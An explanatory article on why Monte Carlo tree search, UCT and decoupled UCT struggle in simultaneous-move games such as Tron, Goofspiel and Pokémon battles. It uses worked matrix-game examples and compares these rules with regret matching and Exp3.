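# Why tree search struggles in simultaneous-move games with many joint actions

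## How tree search works in turn-based games, and what a simultaneous game is

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method that computer programs use to choose moves in games. The program simulates many continuations of the current position, stores them in a tree that grows with each simulation, and spends more simulations on the moves that have done well so far. MCTS appeared in 2006 and soon made programs better at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

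In Go, each player sees the opponent's last move before choosing the next one. In many other games, players choose their moves at the same time. One example is Battlesnake, a programming contest in which each entrant's code steers a snake around a board, usually of 11 by 11 squares, and has 500 milliseconds to choose each move, according to Battlesnake's *A game for programmers*. Under the rules of Battlesnake, the game server sends every snake the same description of the board, collects the replies and then moves all the snakes together. Two snakes can therefore collide on the same square because neither program could see the other's choice before making its own.

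Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, has the same feature on a larger scale. Seven players secretly write orders for all their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a small example. France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy. If the German unit in Munich stays put, the French unit gets in, but if Germany has also ordered that unit to Burgundy, neither enters. Whether the French order was a good one depends on Germany's order, which France could not see when writing its own.

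In a simultaneous-move game, every player chooses an action each turn without seeing what the others choose that turn. A joint action is one combination of these choices, one from each player. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does very well when players take turns, but it is weaker in simultaneous-move games for two reasons. First, simultaneous choice often calls for randomised play, while standard MCTS looks for a single best move. Second, the number of joint actions multiplies with the number of players and units, so a search can run out of simulations after trying only a tiny fraction of them. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) cites an estimate of between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ joint actions per turn in Diplomacy.

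### The four steps of a simulation

Each node in the tree represents a position, and each branch represents a move. The root is the current position. Every simulation has four steps.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a move at each node, using the results it has stored there, until it steps outside the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree as a node.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new position is. In the original method it does this with a playout: it plays random moves to the end of the game and notes who won.
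4. Backup. It passes the result back along the path to the root, and every node on the path updates its visit count and its average result.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move at the root with the most visits.

Since the 1950s, game programmers had relied on minimax search, which assumes that each player will pick the move that is best for them. Minimax covers every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead samples moves, so it misses some by design. Plaat writes that this looked strange to researchers of his generation, but that it worked much better than minimax in Go.

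Everything then hangs on the selection step. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a bandit problem: a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of pulls between learning which machine is best and playing it. They took over an existing rule for this problem, UCB1 (the letters stand for upper confidence bound), and applied it at every node of the tree. The result is UCT, "UCB applied to trees". At each visit the program picks the move *a* with the highest score

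$$\bar{X}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{X}_a$ is the average result of move *a* so far (on a scale from 0 to 1), $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the node. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries: it shrinks each time the program picks the move and creeps up while the program picks others. Its size comes from a standard inequality about averages. If results were independent draws, the true average of a move would exceed its score with probability at most $N^{-4}$, so the score is an optimistic guess that is rarely too low.

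### A node with three moves

Suppose a node has three moves, A, B and C, with true win rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that each try of a move returns exactly its true rate, so luck doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The program first tries each move once. All three now have a bonus of 1.48, so A leads with a score of 2.18, against 1.98 for B and 1.78 for C, and gets the fourth visit. That visit cuts A's bonus to 1.18 and its score to 1.88. B, whose bonus has meanwhile risen a little, is now ahead on 2.17 and gets the fifth visit, and C gets the sixth. At this stage the bonus drowns out the differences in quality and the search is close to even-handed. It does not stay so:

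| Visits to the node | A (0.7) | B (0.5) | C (0.3) | Average result at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 26 | 15 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 824 | 127 | 49 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 9,597 | 310 | 93 | 0.69 |

UCB1 balances the moves' scores. After 1,000 visits all three moves score about 0.83, but A has an average of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.13, while C needs a bonus of 0.53, which it can only have if it has had few visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in general, the number of tries a worse move gets grows only with the logarithm of the total and is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between its average and the best move's. C lies twice as far below A as B does, so in the long run it gets about a quarter as many tries as B. UCB1 never stops trying the bad moves altogether, in case their early results were misleading.

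### Why neglecting moves pays when players take turns

In a turn-based game where both players see everything, some single move is always at least as good as any other choice, including a random mixture of moves. This can be shown by working backwards from the last decision, where the player to move takes the best outcome available. The player who moves before that can therefore assign a definite value to each of their own moves and choose the best, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier move. Hiding one's intentions gains nothing, since the opponent sees the move before replying. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, state that pure strategies, which pick one action with certainty, suffice in these games, while simultaneous games require randomisation if the player is to be unexploitable.

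UCT saves simulations by visiting B and C less often, and the saving multiplies with depth. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that if a search can confine itself to half of the moves at every level, the work of looking *D* levels ahead falls by a factor of $2^D$, which is about a thousand at ten levels. In their experiments on artificial game trees with random payoffs, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, where *B* is the number of moves per position. With eight moves and a depth of eight, that is on the order of 4,000 simulations, against nearly 17 million lines of play in the full tree. Alpha-beta search, the pruned form of minimax that chess programs used, scales in the same way, but UCT could also stop early and accept a small chance of error. Plain Monte Carlo search, which spread its tries evenly, levelled off at a substantial error rate.

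As visits concentrate on the best moves, the average stored at a node approaches its minimax value, the result if both sides play their best from there on. Suppose that after move A the opponent has two replies, one leaving the program with a win rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.7. The early simulations try both replies about equally, so the average below A starts near 0.8, which is too high. But the program also runs UCB for the opponent at that node, with the signs reversed, so visits concentrate on the reply that is worse for the program and the average falls towards the minimax value of 0.7. One level up, the node's average also approaches its minimax value, climbing from 0.59 towards the 0.7 of its best move, as the last column of the table shows. Kocsis and Szepesvári put the remaining error after *n* visits on the order of $\ln n / n$.

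Their proof has a gap because it relies on an independence that does not hold. The results that reach a node are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, since the choices below it keep changing as the search learns. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah and Xie (2019) called the proof incomplete and showed that the search does converge if the bonus grows with a power of *N* instead of its logarithm. Their analysis covered problems in which a move has a definite result. Cömer and colleagues extended it in 2025 to problems with chance events, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). This changes little in practice, because successful programs were already using a polynomial bonus, and the conclusion that the average approaches the value of best play still holds for turn-based games.

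### What AlphaZero added

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position, and UCB has to try every move at least once before it can prefer any. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, deals with both through a neural network. For any position the network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and one number that estimates the expected result (the value). The value takes the place of the playout. The policy guides selection, through a rule with the name PUCT, which in its usual form picks the move with the highest

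$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the move, $P(a)$ its probability under the policy and *c* a constant. Of two untried moves, one that the network rates at 40 per cent starts with forty times the bonus of one rated at 1 per cent, and a move with a tiny probability may never get a visit at all.

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. In training, the program ran a search of 800 simulations for each move, then picked the move with probability proportional to its visits at the root. Training adjusted the network's policy towards those visit shares and its value towards the final result. The visit shares make a better policy than the one the search began with because the search concentrates visits on the moves with the highest values, so *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023)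 describes the search as a "policy improvement operator". The improved network then guides the next search.

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Earlier chess programs that used traditional MCTS were far weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging works well with a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas an explicit minimax carries the largest error up to the root. *Minibal* (2026) calls AlphaZero's approach "a dominant template" for superhuman play in perfect-information games, in which nothing is hidden.

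### Matching pennies

The simplest simultaneous-move game lasts one turn. It is called a matrix game and can be written as a table of payoffs with one cell for each joint action. In matching pennies, for example, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails. *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the row player receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. The game is zero-sum, so the column player loses whatever the row player gains.

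| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row: tails** | 0 | 1 |

The row player has no best move here, because heads is right against heads and wrong against tails. If the row player always shows heads, the column player can always show tails, and the row player gets nothing. The row player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the row player shows heads with probability *p*, the expected payoff is *p* when the column player shows heads and 1 − *p* when the column player shows tails. At *p* = 0.5 the two are equal, so the row player's expected payoff is 0.5 whatever the opponent does. The column player can likewise hold the row player to an expected payoff of 0.5 by showing heads half the time.

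When both do so, neither gains by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. The payoff of 0.5 is the value of the game, which is the expected payoff that equilibrium play guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has such a value, and all of its equilibria give that same payoff.

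Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short: it is the amount that the strategy loses against a best-responding opponent, compared with equilibrium play. Suppose the row player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The opponent's best response is to show tails always, which leaves the row player with 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.1. For a player who always shows heads it is 0.5, the whole value of the game. A strategy can be badly exploitable and still win plenty of games against opponents who fail to notice, so results from matches and figures for exploitability need not agree. (Some papers report NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response; it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.)

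This game has no single best move for a selection rule to concentrate its visits on. Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) note in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* that UCB does not in general converge to the equilibrium, even in games that last a single turn.

Optimal play in a simultaneous game does not always require randomisation. One test is to compare what a player would get by moving first with what they would get by moving second, after seeing the opponent's choice. In matching pennies the row player gets 0 moving first and 1 moving second. The game's value lies between these two payoffs, and Bošanský and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because seeing the opponent's move never hurts. If the row player's payoffs are instead 2 and 0 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the row player gets 3 in either order by choosing the bottom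 row. Seeing the opponent's move gives no advantage in this game, and each player has a single fixed choice that is optimal.

Real games differ in how often they need mixed strategies. Bošanský and colleagues solved small versions of two bidding games and counted the positions where their solution randomised. In Goofspiel, both players bid cards from their hands for a prize card. The version with five cards each has 4,026 positions before the forced last round, and 321 of them, about 8 per cent, needed a mixed strategy: the opening position, 8 of 25 positions in the second round, 66 of 400 in the third and 246 of 3,600 in the fourth. In Oshi-Zumo, where players bid coins to push a wrestler off a board, 30 of about 258,000 positions needed one, all between the second and fifth turns.

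### A tree of matrices

Longer simultaneous-move games are made up of many such tables, or matrices. Each position has a matrix, and each cell leads either to the end of the game or to a new position with its own matrix. Lisý and colleagues mention the name "stacked matrix games". Each cell's value is the value of the game that follows from it, so one can solve the whole game from the bottom up by solving the last matrices, writing their values into the cells that lead to them, solving the matrices that contain those cells, and continuing to the root. The solution is an equilibrium at every position, including those that good play would never reach.

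In a game of at most two turns, both players again start by choosing heads or tails. A mismatch ends the game with 0 for the row player, two tails end it with 1, and two heads lead to a round of matching pennies. That round has a value of 0.5, so the opening matrix has 0.5 and 0 in the heads row and 0 and 1 in the tails row. The row player should choose heads with the probability *p* that makes the opponent's two choices equally good, so 0.5*p* = 1 − *p*. This gives *p* = 2/3 and a value of 1/3 for the whole game.

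The example also shows how an error about a later round affects earlier play. Suppose a program wrongly believed that it was certain to win the second round, and wrote 1 where 0.5 belongs. The opening matrix would look like ordinary matching pennies, and the program would show heads half the time. An opponent who then always showed heads would hold it to 0.25, whereas correct play guarantees 0.33. In a turn-based game, misjudging a position does harm only if it changes which move looks best. In a simultaneous game, the right probabilities depend on the size of the values, so an error can do harm even when the outcomes are ranked correctly.

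Value and exploitability in this strict sense apply only to two-player zero-sum games, which excludes Battlesnake with four snakes and Diplomacy with seven powers. Those games still have equilibria, but different equilibria may give a player different payoffs, and playing one's part in an equilibrium no longer guarantees any particular payoff if the others don't play theirs.

### A simultaneous move is a hidden move

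Players in a simultaneous-move game don't have to move at the same moment, as long as neither knows the other's choice when making their own. Bošanský and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, and then the second player responds. Any simultaneous-move game therefore has an equivalent turn-based form with hidden moves, so methods for games with hidden information, such as those for poker, apply to it.

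Becker and Sunberg observe that methods designed for every kind of hidden information cannot exploit the fact that a simultaneous game breaks down into a sequence of matrices. In poker, the cards stay hidden for many turns, and the right play in one situation depends on what a player would have done with other cards. In a simultaneous-move game, the moves are hidden for only one turn. Once they are revealed, both players see the whole position again, and the best strategy from there depends only on the part of the tree below it.

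## Why the turn-based selection rule fails when moves are simultaneous

UCT assumes that one player acts at each node, but in a simultaneous-move game two players act at every node. One simple adaptation is to treat one player as moving first. Another is to run UCB separately for each player and combine the two choices. Both methods have produced strong programs, but neither reliably finds an equilibrium.

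### Pretending that one player moves first

Tron is a two-player game in which each player steers a motorcycle that leaves a wall behind it, and the first to crash loses. In 2012, Perick, St-Pierre and colleagues noted in *Comparison of Different Selection Strategies in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the earliest MCTS programs for Tron ignored the fact that moves are simultaneous. The programs put the first player's moves at one level of the tree and the second player's replies at the next, and ran UCT unchanged.

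A turn-based selection rule makes one player move first in the tree, which gives the second player information they would not have in the real game. In matching pennies, the row player gets 0 when moving first and 1 when moving second, while the true value is 0.5. More simulations do not help, because 0 and 1 are the correct values for the turn-based version of the game. The search doesn't produce a usable strategy either. If the row player moves first in the tree, heads and tails both score 0, so the scores give no reason to mix them evenly. If the row player moves second, the search recommends copying the opponent's coin, which is impossible when both players choose at once.

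The error carries over to longer games. The two-turn game from the previous section, in which two heads lead to a round of matching pennies, has a value of 1/3. The computed value is 0 if the row player always moves first and 1 if the row player always moves second.

When a search treats simultaneous moves as sequential, the order of the moves determines whether it tends to underestimate or overestimate the program's position. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games* (2013), Lanctot, Wittlinger and colleagues tested a sequential Tron program that always put its own move first. The value this search estimates is a lower bound on the true value, and they suggest that this teaches the program to play safely. But a pessimistic search can also miss good moves. In *Simultaneous Move Games in General Game Playing* (2010), Shafiei Khadem gives an example in which the row player has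 two moves. The first always scores 0. The second scores 100 if the opponent chooses the left column and 0 if the opponent chooses the right. A search that lets the opponent reply second rates both moves at 0, because the opponent will always answer the second move with the right column. Yet the second move is never worse than the first, and it scores 100 if the opponent mistakenly chooses the left column.

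When both players have a single best move, the order of moves doesn't matter, and the sequential tree gives the right value. In Tron, the tree goes wrong when the players are close together and each has to guess which way the other will turn. In competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves in secret every turn, they have to guess for most of the battle. Even so, *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) reports that PokéChamp, a 2025 program that uses a language model to suggest moves, picks its move by assuming the opponent will choose, from a shortlist, the reply that is worst for PokéChamp.

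### One simulation of decoupled UCT

The second method keeps the choices simultaneous. Bošanský and colleagues describe a general template for this, simultaneous-move MCTS (SM-MCTS), in which each node holds a matrix of successor positions, with one cell for each joint action.

1. At the current node, a selection rule picks an action for each player.
2. The two actions together identify one cell of the matrix, and the program moves to the position in that cell.
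3. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and estimates its value, by a playout or with an evaluation function.
4. The result travels back up the path, and each node on the path updates its statistics for the two actions that the players chose there.

The template leaves the selection rule open. The most common choice is decoupled UCT, which runs UCB for each player separately. Player *i* picks the action $a_i$ with the highest

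$$\bar{X}_{a_i} + C_i \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_{a_i}}}$$

where $\bar{X}_{a_i}$ is player *i*'s average result over all simulations in which they chose $a_i$ at this node, $n_{a_i}$ is the number of those simulations, $n$ is the number of visits to the node, and $C_i$ is a constant that sets how much player *i* explores. The formula contains nothing about the other player's action. This keeps the statistics small: two players with 100 actions each need 200 averages, while the matrix has 10,000 cells.

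Bošanský and colleagues illustrate the rule with a node simulated four times, once in each cell. The row player wants a high result and the column player a low one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

The row player's average is 2.5 for top and 0.5 for bottom. Each action has had two tries, so the bonuses are equal and the row player picks top. The column player's averages for left and right are both 1.5. Suppose the tie goes to left and the simulation returns 3 again. The average for left rises to 2, which is bad for the column player, who will pick right next time. As the row player chooses top more often, the average for left moves towards 3 and the average for right towards 2, so the column player settles on right. Top and right is the equilibrium of this matrix, with value 2, so decoupled UCT works as well here as UCT does in Go.

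When the simulations run out, the program can play the most-visited action, or it can draw an action at random with probabilities based on the visit counts. Only the second option can produce a mixed strategy, but many programs choose a single action. For example, *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026), which applies decoupled UCT to games between two teams, takes the action with the best average at the root.

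### How the two players fall into step

UCB was designed for slot machines whose payouts do not depend on anyone else's choices. At a node with two players, the average for an action depends on what the opponent did in the simulations where the player chose that action. To find an equilibrium, a player needs to know how each action does against the opponent's whole mixed strategy. These values differ if the players' choices are correlated, which easily happens in decoupled UCT because each player's rule is deterministic and both rules depend on the same sequence of simulations.

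Matching pennies shows the problem. Suppose both players break ties by choosing heads. In the first simulation both choose heads, so the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 0. In the second, both choose tails because they have not tried it yet, and the payoffs are the same. The row player now averages 1 for each action and the column player averages 0 for each, so only the bonus affects their choices. It makes both players alternate between heads and tails in the same order forever, so their coins always match.

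The average result at the node is 1 instead of the true value of 0.5, even though visits are split evenly between heads and tails, as they should be. If the node is part of a larger tree, the search passes this wrong value up to the position before it. In the two-turn game, this causes the mistake described in the previous section, where the program treats the second round as a sure win and plays heads too rarely in the first.

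### Biased rock-paper-scissors

In matching pennies the final mixture happened to be right. *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games* (Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2009) constructs a game in which it is wrong, using rock-paper-scissors with different payoffs. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the two players' payoffs always add up to 100.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
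| **Rock** | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| **Paper** | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 55 | 50 |

The only equilibrium is to play rock with probability 0.0625, paper with 0.625 and scissors with 0.3125. Against an opponent who does this, each action has an expected payoff of 50, the value of the game. Rock is rare because it loses heavily to paper, which is common because it never does very badly.

Shafiei and colleagues then ran decoupled UCT with *C* = 100 for both players and listed the first 26 simulations of one possible run. Adding up the payoffs in that list shows what goes wrong. After 26 simulations, the two players have identical records:

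| | Tries | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 8 | 46.9 |
| Paper | 12 | 59.6 |
| Scissors | 6 | 35.0 |

Since the rule is deterministic, two players with identical records choose the same action. Both then score 50, so their records stay identical and they keep making the same choices. From then on, neither search samples a round in which rock beats scissors or loses to paper. Over time the averages for rock, paper and scissors all drift towards 50, the bonus decides which action comes next, and each action gets a third of the visits.

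An opponent can exploit the resulting mixture, in which a player chooses each action a third of the time. Against it, rock earns (50 + 25 + 100)/3, or about 58.3, while paper earns about 56.7 and scissors 35. Shafiei and colleagues point out that a player could gain by shifting towards paper, but rock does slightly better. The exploitability of the even mixture is therefore about 8.3 points out of 100. The search cannot detect this from average payoffs, because both players receive 50 on average, as they would in equilibrium.

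In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the two players synchronize their moves in the same way, but there the even mixture is the equilibrium. A programmer who tested decoupled UCT only on this game would therefore conclude that the algorithm worked.

The wrong mixture that the search arrives at also depends on the exploration constants, which programmers usually tune for playing strength. Shafiei and colleagues ran about a million simulations with *C* = 100 for the first player and *C* = 50 for the second. The first player ended up playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.07, 0.12 and 0.81, and the second with 0.03, 0.46 and 0.51. An opponent who always plays rock earns 87.5 against the first mixture and 64 against the second, so both are much more exploitable than the even mixture.

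### Breaking ties at random

Shafiei and colleagues' run shows that decoupled UCT does not always converge to an equilibrium, but it does not show how often the problem occurs or whether a small change would prevent it. The two players' choices synchronize only if their records match exactly, which suggests that a little randomness might break the pattern.

Bošanský and colleagues show how much this can matter with an even simpler game, in which the row player chooses between *a* and *b* and the column player between *A* and *B*.

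| | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 0 | 1 |
| ***b*** | −1 | 0 |

The row player should always choose *a*, which is better than *b* whatever the opponent does, and the column player should always choose *A*, so neither needs to mix. But if both players break ties by taking the first action, they alternate between *a* with *A* and *b* with *B*, get 0 every time, and never discover that one of their actions is better. If they break ties at random, they soon try the other combinations and the search finds the equilibrium.

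In 2016 the same researchers repeated the biased rock-paper-scissors experiment with 100 million simulations. They measured error by NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. With a fully deterministic rule, the error stayed between 0.5 and 0.8. When they made the program choose at random whenever the best scores were less than 0.01 apart, the error fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. Most of the failure in the 2009 example therefore came from how the program broke ties.

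Random tie-breaking did not fully remove the error, and it helped less in larger games. Bošanský and colleagues used it in all their later tests and chose the best exploration constant for each game. In the bidding game Goofspiel, with five cards each and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1, decoupled UCT still had an error above 0.35 after 500 seconds. In a pursuit game on a 4 by 4 grid, where one player's two units chase the other's single unit, its error was 1.16 at best. Both games require mixed strategies. Decoupled UCT did better in a four-card version of Goofspiel that has an equilibrium without randomisation.

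Other selection rules fit the same template and have this weakness to a lesser degree. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* (2014) found that every alternative it tested was less exploitable than UCT. Lisý and colleagues proved that some variants of SM-MCTS approach an equilibrium, and tested two randomized rules, regret matching and Exp3.

### Why an exploitable rule can still win

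Despite these results, programs that use decoupled UCT often play well. CadiaPlayer, which ran UCB for each player in a single tree, was the top-ranked program in an annual general game playing competition from 2007 to 2009 and again in 2012. Entrants receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without further help. The games include turn-based ones.

Perick and colleagues ran a more direct test in Tron, comparing twelve selection rules on a 20 by 20 board with a tenth of a second per move. Each rule ran separately for the two players, as in decoupled UCT, and each pair of rules played 10,000 rounds. UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the constant in UCB with an estimate of how much an action's results vary, was the only rule to beat all eleven others. Ordinary UCB1 came second and won 84 per cent of its rounds against Exp3, even though Exp3 has the better theoretical guarantee. Perick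 and colleagues suggest that the guarantee didn't help with so few simulations because it describes long-run performance.

Lanctot and colleagues ran a similar tournament in 2013. It included the sequential tree and used 100,000 simulations per move on four 13-by-13 boards.

| Program | Games won |
|---|---|
| Decoupled UCB1-Tuned, most-visited move | 62.3% |
| Decoupled UCB1-Tuned, random move by visit share | 54.8% |
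| Sequential UCB1-Tuned | 54.3% |
| Regret matching | 53.1% |
| Sequential UCT | 51.4% |
| Decoupled UCT, most-visited move | 49.1% |
| Decoupled UCT, random move by visit share | 39.5% |
| Exp3 | 35.5% |

Plain decoupled UCT did slightly worse than the sequential version, although its tree describes the game more accurately. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that better exploration mattered more than the choice of tree. Both decoupled programs also lost many games because they randomised the final move. The visit counts include exploratory tries, so a program that draws its move from them will sometimes play a move that the search has already found to be bad. On a small 6 by 6 board, the ranking changed and regret matching came first, but with only 52.2 per cent, and all the programs were within about four points of one another.

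Part of the explanation is that Tron rarely calls for a mixed strategy. Bošanský and colleagues solved it on a 5 by 6 grid, and their solution randomised in only 462 of about 354,000 positions. In games with random payoffs that they generated for comparison, about 70 per cent of positions needed randomisation. A rule that cannot mix properly does only slightly worse in Tron but could do much worse in the random games. Results from one game are therefore a poor guide to results in another. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants for Simultaneous Move Games* (2014), Tak, Lanctot and Winands compared several rules on nine games and found that the ranking depended strongly on the game and the opponent.

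The opponent matters because exploitability is a worst-case measure. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture loses 8.3 points per game to an opponent who always plays rock but earns 65 against one who always plays scissors. The equilibrium mixture earns exactly 50 against every opponent, so it protects a player from losing but, in this game, gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. The weakness of the even mixture shows up in a match only if the opponent happens to play the right reply or learns to.

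This may help explain the success of *Foul Play*, a program by Patrick Mariglia that plays one-against-one Pokémon battles on the website Pokémon Showdown. Earlier versions searched a sequential tree in which the opponent replied after seeing the program's move. They searched every line to a fixed depth, rarely beyond five turns. Mariglia replaced this search with MCTS and decoupled UCT, partly because players in Pokémon choose at the same time, and the new version usually searches the most promising lines to ten turns or more. It has reached first place on the site's rankings in two formats, and in another it has an estimated 88 per cent chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The program is also good at guessing the hidden details of an opponent's team, which contributes to these results, so they can't be credited to the selection rule alone.

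Yu tested the selection rule separately from the rest of the system in PokaiTrainer, which plays the doubles format of Pokémon, where each player controls two Pokémon at a time. PokaiTrainer normally solves each decision with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker that approaches an equilibrium. Yu replaced this with decoupled UCT, ran it for ten times as many iterations, and left the neural network and the rest of the search unchanged. The two versions were about even over 2,048 games against each other, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7 per cent. Against a simple program that looks one turn ahead, the decoupled UCT version won 85.5 per cent of games, compared with 78.5 per cent for the equilibrium version.

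Yu then tested both versions against an opponent designed to exploit them. At each decision, this opponent knew the probability of each action the program might take, but not which action it would draw, and picked the best reply according to the program's own estimates. It won 83.6 per cent of its games against decoupled UCT and 49.6 per cent against the equilibrium version. No human player has that much information, so the 83.6 per cent figure overstates how often decoupled UCT would lose in ordinary play. The decoupled search had also not fully converged. Its error roughly halved when Yu raised the number of iterations tenfold, but it was still 0.24, compared with 0.0009 for the equilibrium solver.

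The equilibrium version lost its protection when Yu made it always play its most probable action instead of randomising. The same opponent then beat it in 77.7 per cent of games, a slightly higher rate than against decoupled UCT under the same restriction.

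## Selection rules that approach an equilibrium, and their cost

Decoupled UCT always picks the action with the highest score, so it can mix actions only by alternating between them, and two players who alternate in the same order become synchronized. Regret matching and Exp3 avoid this by drawing every action at random from a mixed strategy and updating the probabilities as results come in. In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, the average play of two such players approaches an equilibrium. This result extends to a whole game tree only under further conditions, and the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than UCT's in turn-based games.

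### Regret matching

Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps a running total for each action. After every round the player works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's choice, subtracts what they actually earned, and adds the difference to that action's total. The total is the player's regret for the action. If it is positive, the player would have done better by playing that action in every round so far. In the next round the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret:

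$$\sigma(a)=\frac{R^{+}(a)}{\sum_b R^{+}(b)}$$

where $R^{+}(a)$ is the regret for action *a*, or zero if the regret is negative. If no action has a positive regret, the player chooses evenly among them all.

In matching pennies, where the row player receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, both players start with zero regret, so each chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The table shows one possible run.

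| Round | Row's chance of heads | Column's chance of heads | Coins (row, column) | Row's regrets (heads, tails) | Column's regrets (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | heads, heads | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | heads, tails | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | heads, tails | 0, 1 | −2, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | tails, tails | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

In round 1 the row player wins 1 and would have won nothing with tails, so the regret for tails is −1. The column player loses 1 and would have lost nothing with tails, so the regret for tails is 1. Tails is the column player's only action with positive regret, so the column player plays it with certainty in round 2. The row player has no positive regret and keeps tossing a fair coin. The coin lands heads in rounds 2 and 3, missing the column player's tails both times, and the row player's regret for tails rises from −1 to 1. The row player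 switches to tails in round 4 and wins. Both players keep playing tails in rounds 5 and 6. By then the column player's regret for heads has risen to 1, equal to the regret for tails, so the column player goes back to tossing a fair coin.

The strategy of any single round is a poor guide to good play. After round 4 the row player is set to show tails every time, and an opponent who always showed heads would win every round. Regret matching instead outputs the average of the strategies used so far. The row player's average is heads with probability 0.375, which has an exploitability of only 0.125. The column player's average, heads with probability 0.125, is still far from the equilibrium value of 0.5 because four rounds are very few.

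Each simulation returns the result of only one joint action, so a tree search has to estimate what the other actions would have earned. In the method of Lisý and colleagues, every node stores the average result of each cell in its matrix. Suppose a simulation picks row 1 and column 2 and returns *u*. For every other row, the program subtracts *u* from that row's average result in column 2 and adds the difference to the row's regret. It does the same for the column player along row 1. With a small probability γ, it ignores the regrets and picks an action uniformly at random, so that it eventually tries every cell.

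### Exp3

Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", needs to know only the payoffs that the player actually received. It keeps an estimate $\hat{X}_a$ of the total that each action would have earned over all rounds, and plays action *a* with probability

$$\sigma(a)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\eta \hat{X}_a}}{\sum_b e^{\eta \hat{X}_b}}+\frac{\gamma}{|A|},\qquad \eta=\frac{\gamma}{|A|}$$

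where $|A|$ is the number of actions and γ is again the share of random exploration. After playing *a* and receiving a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, the player adds $u/\sigma(a)$ to $\hat{X}_a$. The division corrects for how seldom the player tries an action. If a player chooses an action one time in ten and it pays 1, Exp3 adds 10 to its total, so on average the total grows by 1 a round, just as if the player had chosen the action every time.

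Exp3 changes its strategy much more gradually than regret matching does. With two actions and γ = 0.1, if heads earns 1 in the first round, its total becomes 1/0.5 = 2 and its probability rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. Under regret matching, one lost round moved the column player from an even chance of heads or tails to playing tails with certainty.

### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Both rules are Hannan consistent, a property named after the statistician James Hannan, who studied it in 1957. A player's average regret is the average payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the average payoff the player received. A rule is Hannan consistent if, with probability 1, its average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. It is ε-Hannan consistent if its average regret ends up no higher than ε. A rule that explores at a fixed rate γ is generally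 only ε-Hannan consistent, because it keeps wasting a share of its rounds on exploration.

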